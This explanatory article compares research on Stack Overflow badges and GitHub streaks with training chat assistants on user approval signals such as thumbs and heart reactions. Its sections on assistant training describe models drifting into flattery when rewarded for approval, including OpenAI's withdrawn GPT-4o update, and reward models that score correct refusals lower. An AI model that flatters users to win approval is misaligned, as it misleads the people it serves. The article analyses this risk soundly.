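# What gamified reputation systems reveal about training AI assistants on user engagement feedback

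## How points and user feedback both work as rewards

A reputation system gives a website's users points, badges or ranks for what they contribute, usually based on other users' votes. It is a form of gamification, which means adding game elements to an activity that is not a game. Companies that build AI chat assistants now do something similar when they turn users' reactions to the assistant's answers into a score and train the assistant to write answers that score well.

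A contributor, a person whose posts, edits or code earn points, learns over months which kinds of post bring in votes. Similarly, training makes an assistant more likely to write the kinds of answer that users approved of. Raters are the people whose votes or reactions become a contributor's points or an assistant's reward. In both cases, the designers wanted something hard to measure, such as a correct answer or a user who is better off for having asked, and settled for a proxy, a quantity they could count.

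### Points, privileges and badges on Stack Overflow

Researchers on reputation systems often study Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers that Jeff Atwood and Joel Spolsky founded in 2008. Users ask questions, other users answer, and readers vote both up or down. An upvote gives the author of a post ten points. If the asker accepts an answer, its author gets 15, according to *Quality-aware skill translation models for expert finding on StackOverflow* (2019). A downvote takes two points from the author. Under the rules in Stack Overflow's *Important Reputation Rule Changes* (2010), it also took one from the voter. An asker whose question has gone unanswered can offer a bounty of 50 to 500 of their own points. There is also a limit of 200 points a day, which users mentioned repeatedly when Stack Exchange, the network that includes Stack Overflow, asked them in March 2023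 what was good and what was broken about reputation.

The company sets these values and has changed them. An upvote on a question was worth ten points at launch, five from March 2010, and ten again from November 2019. For the 2010 cut, the company argued that answers have more value than questions and that askers already benefit by getting an answer. It had also noticed that a few users with sizeable scores had asked hundreds or thousands of questions, each of which brought in a trickle of votes. Stack Overflow's *We're Rewarding the Question Askers* (2019) justified the return to ten by arguing that writing a good question takes skill and that the site should celebrate people who do it. Both changes applied to past votes too, so in 2019 the company expected about 2.4 million people to gain points for questions they had already asked.

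Points also give users privileges. Users normally need 15 points to vote up and 125 to vote down. Those with far more can edit other people's posts without review and vote to close questions, and those with the most have many of the moderators' tools. The company explains these privileges by saying, "We don't run this site; the community does!" (quoted in Mazloomzadeh, Uddin and colleagues, 2021, *Reputation Gaming in Stack Overflow*).

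Stack Overflow has recently removed the lowest of these point requirements. Commenting once required 50 points, but the company opened it to every registered user (*A new look for comments*, 2025). It then did the same for the public chat rooms, which had required 20 (Stack Overflow, 2026). The company had already acknowledged that newcomers find points hard to earn (*Community products roadmap update November 2025*, 2025). For users still below the voting thresholds, it introduced "free votes", saying that early voting is among the most effective ways to get new users to come back (Stack Overflow, 2025).

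Tying powers to points assumes that a person who writes popular posts will also judge other people's posts well. One participant in the 2023 discussion doubted this because answering and moderating take different skills. Another had seen a user post a single question, stay away for ten years and gain moderation powers from the votes it kept receiving. Others replied that such cases are too rare to matter much.

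Users can earn bronze, silver and gold badges as well as points. Stack Overflow's *Reversal and Pundit Badges* (2009) describes Atwood's policy of looking for good behaviour that the existing points and badges did not cover. Some badges depend on an audience. *A Survey of Incentives and Mechanism Design for Human Computation Systems* (2016) gives the example of "Famous Question", a gold badge for the author of a question with 10,000 views. Others are threshold badges, which contributors earn by performing a particular action a set number of times. "Civic Duty", for example, requires casting 300 votes, and nobody else has to approve of them. Badges for a particular subject, such as a programming language, combine the two principles. *Social Big Data Analytics of Consumer Choices* (2017) lists bronze, silver and gold versions at total scores of 100, 400 and 1,000, and the gold badge also requires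 at least 200 answers. The site also ranks everyone above 200 points in something like a league table.

Stack Overflow's points system now handles far fewer posts. Users asked 1,304 questions in July 2026, compared with 207,000 in March 2014, according to Huxiu's *Stack Overflow月度新提问量降至1304个，AI工具与社区文化导致衰退* (2026), which attributes the decline to both AI tools and the site's strict moderation. The company disputes that the site is dying. In a post that Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026) reproduces, it reports that 64% of respondents to its 2026 survey visit less often for simple questions, but that developers come with harder questions and to check what an AI has told them. Much of the research on the site's points dates from its busier years.

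### How approval trains an assistant

A chat assistant is a language model, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company turns such a model into a product. The developers start with a model that has already learned to predict text and train it on ideal answers written by people or other models. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt and reward signals give each answer a score. Each update shifts the weights slightly to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely, and the process repeats with new prompts.

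OpenAI's score combines correctness, helpfulness, safety, agreement with its published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like the answer. The weight given to each factor shapes the resulting assistant.

People cannot vote on every answer that a model writes during training, so companies train a second model, the reward model, to predict their votes. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained one at Meta on heart reactions, which users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach to a message. They collected a million past answers, each with up to ten turns of the conversation before it, and labelled an answer 1 if the user had left a heart and 0 if not. The reward model learned from these examples to estimate the probability that a new answer would receive a heart. During reinforcement learning, the assistant wrote four candidate answers to a prompt,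 which no user saw. The reward model scored them based on what it had learned from earlier users' reactions, and the developers trained the assistant towards the one that scored best.

Researchers usually write the aim of such training as a single quantity, J, to make as large as possible:

J(π) = E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π₀ )

Here x is a prompt and y is an answer to it. The assistant in training, π, is treated as a rule that gives every possible answer a probability, and π₀ is the model it started from. The reward for answer y to prompt x is r(x, y), and E[ ] is the average over the training prompts and the answers that π writes to them. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far π has moved from π₀. To compute it, one divides each answer's probability under π by its probability under π₀, takes the logarithm, and averages over the same prompts and answers. KL is zero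 when the two models are identical, and it grows as the assistant comes to favour answers that the starting model would seldom have given. The KL penalty is β times KL, where β is a positive number that developers choose to set how strongly training discourages moving away from π₀. Developers include the penalty partly because a reward model has learned from ordinary answers, and its scores for very unusual ones are unreliable.

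The exact solution to this problem multiplies each answer's old probability by exp(r/β), then rescales the results so that they add up to one. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to give a frank answer and a flattering one, and the flattering one earns a reward 0.2 higher. At the optimum, the flattering answer is 2.7 times as likely as the frank one if β is 0.2, and about 22,000 times as likely if β is 0.02. Real training stops short of the optimum, but the calculation shows how a slight preference among raters can become a strong tendency in the model.

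The penalty limits how far the assistant moves but does not correct its direction. *Steering User Behavior with Badges* (Anderson, Huttenlocher and colleagues, 2013) includes a similar penalty in its mathematical model of human contributors. In that model, the contributor's own preferences determine the penalty for straying, whereas the developer sets it when training an assistant.

### The signals that companies collect

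Explicit signals are feedback that users give on purpose, such as pressing a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button or choosing the better of two answers. Companies infer implicit signals from behaviour. Han and colleagues also call hearts "implicit", but hearts count as explicit here because users leave them on purpose.

| Signal | Kind | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up or thumbs-down | Explicit | The reason for the verdict; whether the answer was true |
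| Heart reaction | Explicit | Useful answers that stir no feeling |
| Choice between two answers | Explicit | Whether either answer was good enough |
| Tone of the user's next message | Implicit | Mistakes that the user has not noticed |
| Continuing the conversation | Implicit | Whether the user is interested or still stuck |
| Returning the next day or the next week | Implicit | Which answer brought the user back, and whether the visits do any good |
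| Keeping an edit that the assistant made | Implicit | Faults that come to light later |

The biggest gap in explicit signals is that most users don't give any. Only about 0.1% of Meta AI's messages receive a heart, and Han and colleagues had to raise the share of such examples to 10% of their training data. They gave a good answer that the user read and closed the same label as a bad one. The hearts also clustered in a few uses, namely emotional bonding with the AI, recommendations and personal writing, and users often left one as a goodbye. Few people send a heart in response to a refusal, so the reward model gave lower scores to some correct refusals. Filtering the data barely helped, and the team relied on a separate safety reward to compensate.

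There is still a good case for collecting these signals. The usual alternative is to pay annotators who follow written guidelines, but Han and colleagues object that the annotators' verdicts then reflect what researchers think users want. OpenAI has often found thumbs data useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

A company can use the same feedback signal in three places, and the first is the training reward. OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards for its April 2025 update of GPT-4o. It withdrew the update within days because the model had become too agreeable.

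Developers can also use the same signal to decide whether a model is ready for release. OpenAI runs A/B tests, which give different versions of a product to random groups of users, and compares thumbs ratings, side-by-side choices and patterns of use. Meta can do part of this evaluation without users by using its reward model. Han and colleagues had several versions of the assistant answer the same 10,000 prompts, then used the reward model to predict how likely each answer was to get a heart and averaged the predictions for each version. Across ten versions, that average correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts in Meta's live tests. They propose holding back any version that scores poorly. They also want separate checks on helpfulness and factual accuracy, because the score mostly captures a positive tone.

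The remaining use is to meet business targets. Consumer services commonly track engagement (how much and how often people use a product) and retention (the share of users who return within a set period). Neither measures whether the product benefits anyone. Han and colleagues chose hearts partly for their link with retention. When the share of hearts in a user's first-day feedback was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the user would still be active in the second week were 8% higher. The same difference in the share of thumbs-up went with 5% higher odds, and in the share of thumbs-down with 7% lower odds. The analysis controlled for first-day use, but this is still a correlation, and people who already like chatbots may both leave hearts and return. Retention itself was a poor candidate for a reward model. Han and colleagues warn that signals that come so long after an answer are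 much harder to predict from it.

Checks are weaker when they all rely on the same signal. If developers train a model on approval and then use approval to decide whether to release it, neither step will catch faults that users enjoy. The correlation of 0.95 does not rule this out, because it is good evidence that the reward model can predict hearts, but not that users who give more hearts are better served. Nobody had trained those ten versions directly on hearts before the test, and such training might make hearts a less reliable measure.

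### Who acts, who rates and who writes the rules

| | Stack Overflow | Chat assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts | Many contributors, each with a separate score | One model, in conversation with all its users |
| Who rates | Other users, and the asker who accepts an answer | Users, paid annotators, and reward models that imitate them |
| Who writes the rules | The company, often after public argument with users | The company that trains the model |
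| What a high score changes | A person's standing and powers | The weights, and through them later answers |

Stack Overflow and AI assistants get their ratings from different kinds of people. A wrong answer on Stack Overflow stays in public view, where strangers who know the subject can vote it down. An assistant's answer usually has one reader, who asked because they did not know the answer. Companies also decide who may rate. Stack Overflow long required people to earn a few points from their peers before they could vote, while an assistant's users can give a thumbs up or down on their first day.

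Neither contributors nor models decide how their own work is rewarded, but contributors can at least argue about it. The 2023 discussion of reputation drew 71 answers, several with detailed counter-proposals.

### Goodhart's law and the limits of the comparison

In 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart remarked, about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once a government relies on it for control. The popular version, Goodhart's law, is that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. For example, a town might judge its libraries by the number of loans, which for years is a fair guide to how much people read. If the council then ties each library's budget to that number, a librarian could halve the loan period so that slow readers have to renew. Loans could rise by a third even though people read the same amount as before.

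Votes and hearts both track something valuable up to a point, and a site or company that ignored them would lose useful information. But relying on them becomes riskier as the pressure to maximize them grows, and that pressure may be very different for people and models.

Among a million contributors to a website, some will chase votes and many will not, and readers can choose between their answers. Training changes one model that serves everyone, so a shift in its weights reaches all users at once. The company can also restore an earlier version of the model, while a website can't restore its contributors' earlier behavior.

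Contributors know the rules because the site publishes them, so they can plan around a threshold, cheat, or decide that a rule is silly. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely whether or not anything in the model represents why they scored well. An assistant could therefore drift into flattery that a human contributor would have had to choose.

People also bring their own motives. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues describe programmers who take part to learn, belong to a community and win recognition from peers and employers. Spolsky, in *A Dusting of Gamification* (2018), on Joel on Software, compares a downvote to a slap in the face and an upvote to a compliment for a cook who has toiled in the kitchen all day, because it is good to know that the work made a difference. If Spolsky is right, points motivate contributors partly because they show whether the work helped someone,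 and a contributor with professional pride may decline to post something wrong even if it would be popular. An assistant also has tendencies from its earlier training, and the KL penalty preserves some of them, but only as far as the developers' choice of β allows.

Finally, people can ignore points or leave the site. Anderson and colleagues treat everything a person does away from the site as one more option available at every step. Many people have stopped posting questions on Stack Overflow, though AI tools and strict moderation probably had more to do with that than the points did. A model in training has no way to leave, and it can't ignore rewards because every update changes its weights. How much this difference matters depends on how many contributors carry on as before when a reward comes within reach, and badge sites keep records detailed enough to count them.

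## Badge thresholds and streaks, and who responds to them

A badge steers contributors if having it within reach changes how much they do on a site or what they do there. Psychologists described part of this effect long before websites had badges. According to the goal-gradient hypothesis, effort grows as a reward gets closer. Researchers first saw this in animals and later in customers with loyalty cards. *The Phantom Steering Effect in Q&A Websites* (Hoernle, Kehne and colleagues, 2020) describes a loyalty-card study in a coffee shop. Customers who filled their cards and handed them in bought coffee more often as they approached a free cup, but those who never finished a card showed no noticeable change.

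Research on badges has similarly moved from describing steering as something contributors in general do to examining how many of them do it.

### A model of effort near a threshold

Most of the later studies start from Anderson and colleagues' mathematical model. It treats a contributor's life as a series of actions, such as asking a question, answering one, voting or doing something away from the site. A list of probabilities, p, represents the contributor's habits, with one entry for each type of action. If the site has no badges, each action is a random draw from p.

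A badge gives the contributor a reason to draw from a different list, x. Departing from habit carries a penalty, ‖x − p‖², which is the sum of the squared differences between x and p for each type of action. The penalty is small for small departures and rises steeply as they get larger.

A badge is worth V to its holder at every step from the moment they earn it. After each action, the contributor stays on the site with probability θ and otherwise leaves for good, so a distant badge is worth less than a near one. If a is the contributor's tally of actions so far, the value of their position is

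U(a) = (V for each badge held) + θ · Σ xᵢ · U(a + one action of type i) − ‖x − p‖²

The middle term is the average value of the positions the next action might lead to. At every tally, the contributor chooses the x that maximizes U.

One solves the problem backwards from the threshold. Once a contributor has the badge, departing from habit brings a penalty and no reward, so the best x is p. This gives the value of having reached the threshold, which determines the best x one action short of it, then two actions short, and so on back to the start.

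The solution is simplest with only two types of action, voting and everything else. Let p and x now stand for the voting probabilities alone. Any increase in voting reduces everything else by the same amount, so the penalty for deviating becomes 2(x − p)². If one more vote improves the contributor's prospects by v, they should maximize vx − 2(x − p)², which gives x = p + v/4. Someone who normally votes in 10% of their actions would vote in 20% if v were 0.4.

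In the full model, v changes as the contributor nears the badge. It equals θ times the difference in value between being one vote nearer the badge and staying put. Suppose that θ is 0.99, the badge is worth 0.1 a step and the contributor habitually votes 10% of the time. They should vote 12.5% of the time when they are 30 votes short of the badge, 15% at 20 votes short, 19% at ten and 24% for the last vote, then return to 10% once they have earned it. An early vote is worth less because the contributor may leave before casting the many votes that must follow it.

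In Anderson and colleagues' example, which has three types of action, users draw the extra effort partly from other activities on the site and partly from their lives outside it. A badge can therefore both increase participation and redirect it.

In the model, if θ is 0.99, a contributor takes about 100 actions before leaving. Without a badge, someone who devotes 5% of them to the rewarded activity would do it about five times, yet in one simulation the most effective threshold for that person was 75, because an easier badge stops motivating people too soon. Two badges for the same activity work best in the model if they are about equally valuable and roughly evenly spaced, and badges add most to activities that people would otherwise seldom choose.

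### The same trade-off in training an assistant

The penalty for departing from habit resembles the KL penalty in training an assistant. Anderson and colleagues were not writing about language models, so this is only an analogy, but it can be used for calculations.

Suppose an assistant uses a flattering style in 10% of its answers, and this style earns 0.1 more reward than the alternative. Under a KL penalty with weight β, the best policy multiplies the odds of flattery, initially one to nine, by exp(0.1/β). If β is 0.05, the factor is 7.4 and the share of flattering answers rises to about 45%. If β is 0.02, the factor is 148 and the share rises to about 94%.

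The table compares this with the one-step version of the badge model. The incentive, relative to the penalty for moving, is 2.5 times as strong in the second column as in the first for both the contributor and the assistant.

| Starting share | Contributor, v = 0.4 | Contributor, v = 1 | Assistant, β = 0.05 | Assistant, β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11% | 26% | 7% | 60% |
| 10% | 20% | 35% | 45% | 94% |

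The contributor's 20% and the assistant's 45% are not comparable, because v and the reward are in different units, but we can compare how each responds to a stronger incentive. The contributor's gain in percentage points is proportional to v, whether the habit was rare or common. The assistant's odds of using a style grow exponentially with the incentive, so a rare style can barely appear at one setting of β and dominate at another. The badge model also allows people to take up something new, but a KL penalty keeps a style at zero if the starting model never uses it.

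The analogy also makes the description of people look more precise than it is. Developers know β and can read the reward directly, but V stands for whatever a badge means to someone, and Anderson and colleagues assume that it has a value. The analogy also covers only a single step, because nothing in the training objective counts towards a threshold.

### Voting before and after two badges

To test their model, Anderson and colleagues used Stack Overflow's records from its launch in July 2008 to the end of 2010. They studied two badges for voting, which suit the test because users can see exactly how many votes they still need. For each badge, they averaged the winners' activity on each day from 60 days before the award to 60 days after. They left out anyone who wasn't active for at least 60 days both before and after the award, so that people joining or leaving the site wouldn't distort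 the averages.

Users earn the Civic Duty badge by casting 300 votes on questions or answers. Both kinds of vote increased substantially before the award and fell back almost immediately afterward to near their earlier level. Winners asked and answered questions at about the same rate throughout, so the extra votes added to their total activity on the site.

The Electorate badge requires 600 votes on questions, plus at least one question vote for every four answer votes. Question votes rose and fell as they had for Civic Duty. But answer votes declined in the days before the award, which suggests that some contributors were switching from voting on answers to voting on questions.

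Anderson and colleagues also looked at what contributors did next at each combination of question votes and answer votes. Far from the Electorate threshold, people mostly kept to their existing mix. As they neared 600 question votes, they voted more on questions, most strongly just before the threshold, and then shifted away from question votes after reaching it.

All of this has the shape the model predicts, but Anderson and colleagues compared only the general shape of the curves and did not estimate p, V or θ for any real contributor. Their averages cannot show whether everyone voted a little more or a few people voted much more.

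### Phantom steering

Another problem is that lining up the records on the day of the award produces a bump in activity even if nobody cares about the badge, as Hoernle and colleagues showed.

A contributor whose voting rate never changes can still seem to make a special effort on the day they reach a badge threshold. If they toss a coin each day and cast ten votes on questions for heads and none for tails, they average five a day. The day they reach 600 votes must be a ten-vote day, because they cast no votes on the other days. A graph centred on that day therefore shows ten votes on day 0 and an average of five on every other day. Hoernle and colleagues call this phantom steering.

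They proved that, for a contributor whose days are independent of each other and who faces a high threshold, the expected number of actions on the day of the award is

mean + variance / mean

The formula uses the mean and variance of the contributor's ordinary daily count. In the example the variance is 25, so the formula gives 5 + 25/5 = 10. Someone who cast exactly five votes every day would have a variance of zero and no bump. The effect therefore depends on activity varying from day to day, as it does for most people who use a website.

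Phantom steering cannot explain everything that Anderson and colleagues saw. If each day's activity is independent of the others, it affects only the day of the award (day 0). If people are active in bursts, it produces a wider bump, but the bump should extend about as far after the award as before it. The observed increase built up before the award and ended almost immediately afterward, so at least some contributors were probably responding to the badge.

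To find out how many people respond to a badge, Hoernle and colleagues studied the daily question votes of 6,916 people who won the Electorate badge between January 2017 and April 2019, from five weeks before the award to five weeks after. They compared three statistical models: one in which the badge has no effect, one in which everyone responds equally, and one in which each person has their own strength of response, from zero to one. The third model predicted held-out data best, with an average squared error of 0.126, compared with 0.174 for the equal-response model and 0.179 for the no-effect model.

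By this measure, 20.9% of winners responded strongly, 41.8% did not respond, and 37.3% fell in between. At their peak, the strong responders cast about 15 more question votes a day than usual. After the award they almost stopped voting, whereas the badge model predicts that people return to their old habits.

In the journal version of the study, *The phantom steering effect in Q&A websites* (2022), Hoernle, Kehne and colleagues estimate that only about 5–30% of people who earn such rewards respond to them. These percentages exclude people who tried for a badge and gave up, as well as the many who never came close.

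The conclusion that most winners are indifferent is also less certain than it sounds, because it depends on counting the middle group as indifferent. Hoernle and colleagues assumed that people who respond to the badge differ only in how strongly they respond, not in when, and they acknowledge that this assumption fits the middle group poorly. The safer conclusion is that about two in five Electorate winners voted as they would have without the badge.

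A small survey is consistent with this. Hoernle and colleagues paid 70 Stack Overflow users $10 each to answer questions about their motives, and participants could choose several. About 87% said they took part to increase their own knowledge, 69% to contribute to the community, 50% to raise their reputation score and 24% to earn badges. Among those who voted on posts, only 13% gave badges as a reason for voting. People may not know or admit what motivates them, so their answers are weaker evidence than records of their activity.

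Even a small group of badge winners can matter to a site, though. Winners of the Electorate badge are only 0.18% of the people who vote on Stack Overflow, but they have cast 38.4% of all votes.

Kuśmierczyk and Nørvåg (2018), in *On Validation and Predictability of Digital Badges' Influence on Individual Users*, estimated higher figures for two editing badges. They compared each winner's average editing rate before and after the award, and checked whether the change was larger than the changes around randomly chosen dates in the same person's history. They then adjusted the results using age, location and profile statistics, assuming that people who respond to badges resemble each other. They concluded that 58% of those who won Research Assistant, which takes 50 edits to the pages that describe tags, had been aiming for it. The figure was 47% for Copy Editor, which takes 500 edits to posts.

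These figures may differ from 20.9% because the badges reward different activities and the studies used different criteria. Kuśmierczyk and Nørvåg counted any sufficiently large change in a person's average rate, while Hoernle and colleagues looked for a particular pattern of rise and fall. Classifications of individuals are also unreliable. When Kuśmierczyk and Nørvåg tried a second method on the Research Assistant winners, it agreed with the first for only 70% of them. The true share probably varies from badge to badge, and neither study supports the idea that nearly every winner was trying to earn the badge.

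### Contributors who speed up after a badge

Some contributors become more active after an award. *One Size Does Not Fit All* (Yanovsky, Hoernle and colleagues, 2020) studied about 14,000 people who had earned Stack Overflow's silver badge for 80 edits, 2,687 of whom went on to earn the gold badge for 500. The study grouped the editors by how many days a week they edited and how many edits they made on those days. The least active group made less than one edit a week, the middle group one to eight, and the most active group more than eight.

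Thirty days before earning the silver badge, the three groups edited at about the same rate. Just before the award, the busiest group sped up sharply and kept up that pace for weeks. The middle group settled slightly above its earlier rate, and the least active group returned to its earlier rate. Yanovsky and colleagues suggest that a first serious badge can prompt some people to collect more.

That may be true, but the way they grouped people exaggerates the contrast. They appear to have sorted people by their whole record, including the period after the badge, so anyone who edited a lot afterwards, for whatever reason, was likely to land in the busiest group.

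The behaviour of people who won both badges is better evidence. Most of them kept up or increased their editing between silver and gold, then cut back considerably once they had gold and no higher editing badge remained. Voting followed a similar pattern. People who won only the silver voting badge kept voting at about the same rate, while those who later won gold voted much more between the two awards and less after the second. One would expect both patterns if some contributors kept working towards the next badge, as Anderson and colleagues' model of several badges implies. But people who lost interest after silver could never reach gold, so the gold winners were bound to look persistent between the two awards.

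The 2,676 people who earned gold badges for both voting and editing made about 3.7 million of Stack Overflow's 8.5 million edits. They most often earned silver for voting first, then silver for editing, gold for voting and gold for editing. Yanovsky and colleagues take this order as a sign that people aim for the nearest badge. But voting takes one click and editing takes much longer, so someone who never looked at the badges might easily earn them in the same order.

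Yanovsky and colleagues also checked for phantom steering. If the bump in voting at 600 question votes came only from lining up the records, a similar bump should appear at any other number. They redrew the graph around the day when people cast their 590th vote, and then their 610th. The 590 graph looked much like the one for 600, perhaps because many people passed both numbers on the same day. At 610 the spike was much lower, and activity was already falling well before that day. The badge therefore caused at least part of the original bump.

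Yanovsky and colleagues applied Hoernle and colleagues' method to their own groups and found that about 38% of the middle group and 12% of the busiest group responded to badges. The busiest contributors would apparently have done most of their work anyway. Yanovsky and colleagues therefore advise designers to concentrate on the middle group, who contribute regularly and are more responsive.

### What happened when sites launched new badges

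Researchers can better test a badge's effect when a site introduces it late, because they can observe the same activity before the badge existed. Comparing winners before and after they earn a badge does not show what they would have done if it had never existed.

Kusmierczyk and Gomez-Rodriguez (2017), in *Harnessing Natural Experiments to Quantify the Causal Effect of Badges*, studied three badges that Stack Overflow introduced in July 2010 or soon afterwards, each awarded for doing something once. Contributors earn Tag Editor for editing the page that describes a tag, Promoter for offering a bounty of points on their own question, and Investor for offering one on somebody else's.

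The researchers measured how long people took to perform each action after earning the points it required. To account for the site's normal fluctuations, they compared the change at the real launch with the changes at many dates when nothing had launched.

| Badge | What a contributor has to do | Change in the rate of first-time actions | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tag Editor | Edit the description of a tag | More than fourfold increase | 0.004 |
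| Investor | Offer a bounty on another person's question | More than fourfold increase | 0.017 |
| Promoter | Offer a bounty on one's own question | No significant change | 0.309 |

Kusmierczyk and Gomez-Rodriguez attribute the difference to what people gain from the action itself. Someone who offers a bounty on their own question may get the answer they need, and contributors were already offering bounties about ten times as often as they did either of the other actions. Describing a tag mostly helps strangers. Before the Tag Editor badge existed, the roughly 6,500 people allowed to edit these descriptions had made only about 100 edits.

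The same pattern appeared among the tags. After the launch, the rate of new descriptions rose about tenfold for the less popular half of tags but did not change for the most popular 1%, presumably because describing a tag that thousands of people use was already satisfying. This fits Anderson and colleagues' prediction that badges add most to activities people would otherwise rarely choose.

The site also benefited, at least for a time. Tags gained descriptions faster than in a simulation without the badge, but the pace returned to normal once contributors had described the tags that only the badge made worth the effort. After the Investor badge launched, questions with a bounty from someone other than the asker also got their first answers sooner.

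Part of the increase after Stack Overflow introduced the Tag Editor badge may have come from people discovering a new feature, since the site had opened tag descriptions to its community only shortly before. Kusmierczyk and Gomez-Rodriguez acknowledge that their method cannot rule out a hidden cause that coincided with a badge's launch.

In *Gamifying with badges*, Bornfeld and Rafaeli examined the launch of 22 badges on three large Stack Exchange sites and found that most had the intended effect. This is compatible with Hoernle and colleagues' results, because a few strongly motivated people can raise a site's total activity even if most of those who earn the badge were not trying to earn it.

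*Fostering Public Good Contributions with Symbolic Awards* (Gallus, 2017) reports an experiment on Wikipedia that came closer to isolating the effect of the award itself. The experiment gave randomly chosen volunteers a purely symbolic award, so recipients had not previously done better work than the others. According to a summary from Innovation Growth Lab, the awards had a sizeable effect on whether newcomers stayed, and the effect lasted for the following four quarters. Anderson and colleagues' model assumes that an award stops influencing behaviour once a person has it and no other badge is in reach. The Wikipedia volunteers had no threshold to reach, yet the award apparently encouraged them to carry on, so recognition may affect people differently from a target.

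### When GitHub removed its streak counters

Some rewards, such as streaks, have no endpoint. GitHub, a site where programmers store code and work on it together, used to show two streaks on every developer's profile. The current streak was the number of consecutive days with at least one contribution, and the other was the developer's longest streak ever. GitHub removed both without warning on 19 May 2016.

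Moldon, Strohmaier and Wachs (2020), in *How Gamification Affects Software Developers*, used this as a natural experiment. They reconstructed the daily streaks of 433,138 developers from public records of their contributions. They excluded automated accounts and developers with fewer than 100 commits (saved changes to code). They also excluded developers whose location was unknown, because a streak depends on when midnight falls.

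Long streaks became rarer after the counters disappeared. Moldon and colleagues compared streaks that began on Mondays in the first ten weeks of 2016 with those from the same weeks of 2017. Among streaks of at least 14 days, the share that went beyond 100 days fell from 4.4% to 2.0%. The average length of streaks longer than 14 days fell from nearly 26 days to 22. Comparing the same weeks controls for seasonal effects, but not for a gradual loss of interest in streaks. However, the share of developers with a streak had one of its largest drops in three years right after the counters disappeared, which is hard to attribute to a slow trend. Developers whose streaks had already passed 200 days did not react immediately.

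The effect on weekend work was much smaller. In the year before the change, 21.88% of contributions fell on a weekend, compared with 21.79% in the year after. For developers who achieved a streak of at least 20 days, the share fell from 24.33% to 23.99%. Moldon and colleagues also found a statistically significant sudden drop at the time of the change. When they repeated the test with false dates, no earlier week in 2016 produced as large a drop, although some weeks in September and October came close. The estimate depends heavily on how much data it includes. It was 9.9 percentage points with one week on either side of the change and 2.4 points with three. The counters may have drawn some people back to work at weekends, but the yearly figures suggest this made little difference overall.

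The clearest sign that developers had been working to keep their streaks going is how often they made only one contribution in a day, the minimum needed to extend a streak. Within streaks of at least 60 days, they did this on 36% of days before the streak counters were removed and 32% after. Near the end of a long streak, the share was above 40% before the removal and about 36% after. Moldon and colleagues doubt that many of these single contributions were valuable, though they did not assess the code. Since the share was still about a third without the counters, most one-contribution days probably had other causes.

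Moldon and colleagues identified more than 1,600 developers who had copied a template for a challenge to write code on 100 days in a row. Many abandoned their streaks when GitHub removed its streak counters. Others reached 100 days without a counter, and many of them stopped before day 105. They behaved much like people approaching a badge, although GitHub offered no reward for reaching 100 days.

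Streaks also seem to have spread between acquaintances. Before the change, 38.6% of developers who had kept a streak of at least eight days were connected to someone else who had. A year later, the figure was 26.5%, partly because fewer people had streaks. After allowing for this, Moldon and colleagues found that connected developers had become less alike in whether they kept up streaks of 15 or 32 days, but not of eight days.

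These figures probably understate the counters' effect, because GitHub kept the coloured calendar that shows each developer's activity over the past year, and developers could still use it to display an unbroken record.

### Thresholds in AI companies

When an assistant in training is rewarded for one answer at a time, the reward depends on the prompt and the answer, not on how many hearts earlier answers received. Even if flattery earns a higher reward, one should therefore not expect the assistant to flatter more as it nears some total, or to flatter less after reaching it. Many contributors go back to their habits after an award, but an assistant's weights stay the same after training until somebody changes them. A reward for a whole conversation could behave more like a threshold, because an early answer might then help the assistant reach a later goal.

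Two in five Electorate winners ignored the badge, which would limit the damage from a badly chosen threshold, but a single assistant also has no equivalent of that group.

Threshold-chasing may better describe a company that sets itself a usage target, as OpenAI has done for daily users. The company can see how far it is from the target and can move staff from other work to whatever raises the number fastest. If it behaved like the contributor in Anderson and colleagues' model, it would pursue users harder as it neared the target and ease off afterwards, unless managers set a higher one. This is a conjecture, because the badge studies are about individuals rather than organisations. Some companies may resemble the contributors who never changed their habits.

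GitHub's streak counter treated a day with one contribution the same as a day of hard work. A count of daily users does the same if one short message is enough to be counted. A product team could raise that count by prompting people to open the app briefly, without giving them anything more useful. Checking how many of the additional visits barely qualify would help reveal this.

Phantom steering is a risk here too. Daily use fluctuates, and records tend to fall on unusually busy days. A company that credits a record to whatever it released that week may be explaining a spike that would have happened anyway, a mistake that an A/B test avoids.

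## What rewards do to the quality of contributions

Most research on badges measures how much people do rather than whether their answers are right. A site that rewards quantity may get less accurate answers. Economists encountered a similar problem when they studied how firms should pay employees.

### The multitask problem

A factory that pays workers for each item they make may get more items of worse quality. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) presents a mathematical theory of jobs with several parts, only some of which the employer can measure. Paying for the measurable parts makes people work harder but draws their attention away from the rest. One example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect students' curiosity and creative thinking, and the theory shows that a fixed salary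 can work better.

Suppose a contributor spends ten hours a week answering programming questions. A careful answer takes an hour because the contributor tests the code, and it is right 90% of the time. A hasty answer takes half an hour and is right 60% of the time. Each right answer adds 1 unit of value for readers, and each wrong one subtracts 1.

| In ten hours | Careful | Hasty |
|---|---|---|
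| Answers | 10 | 20 |
| Right / wrong | 9 / 1 | 12 / 8 |
| Value to readers | 8 | 4 |
| Points, at 10 for every answer | 100 | 200 |
| Points, at +10 for a right answer and −2 for a wrong one | 88 | 104 |

If the site awards points for every answer, haste doubles the contributor's points and halves the value to readers. The last row adds voting, using Stack Overflow's values for an upvote and a downvote, and assumes that each answer gets one vote and that voters never make a mistake. Even under these assumptions, voting only narrows the hasty contributor's lead. A downvote would have to subtract more than about 4.3 points to reverse it. On the real site, an excellent answer can collect hundreds of votes, which favours care.

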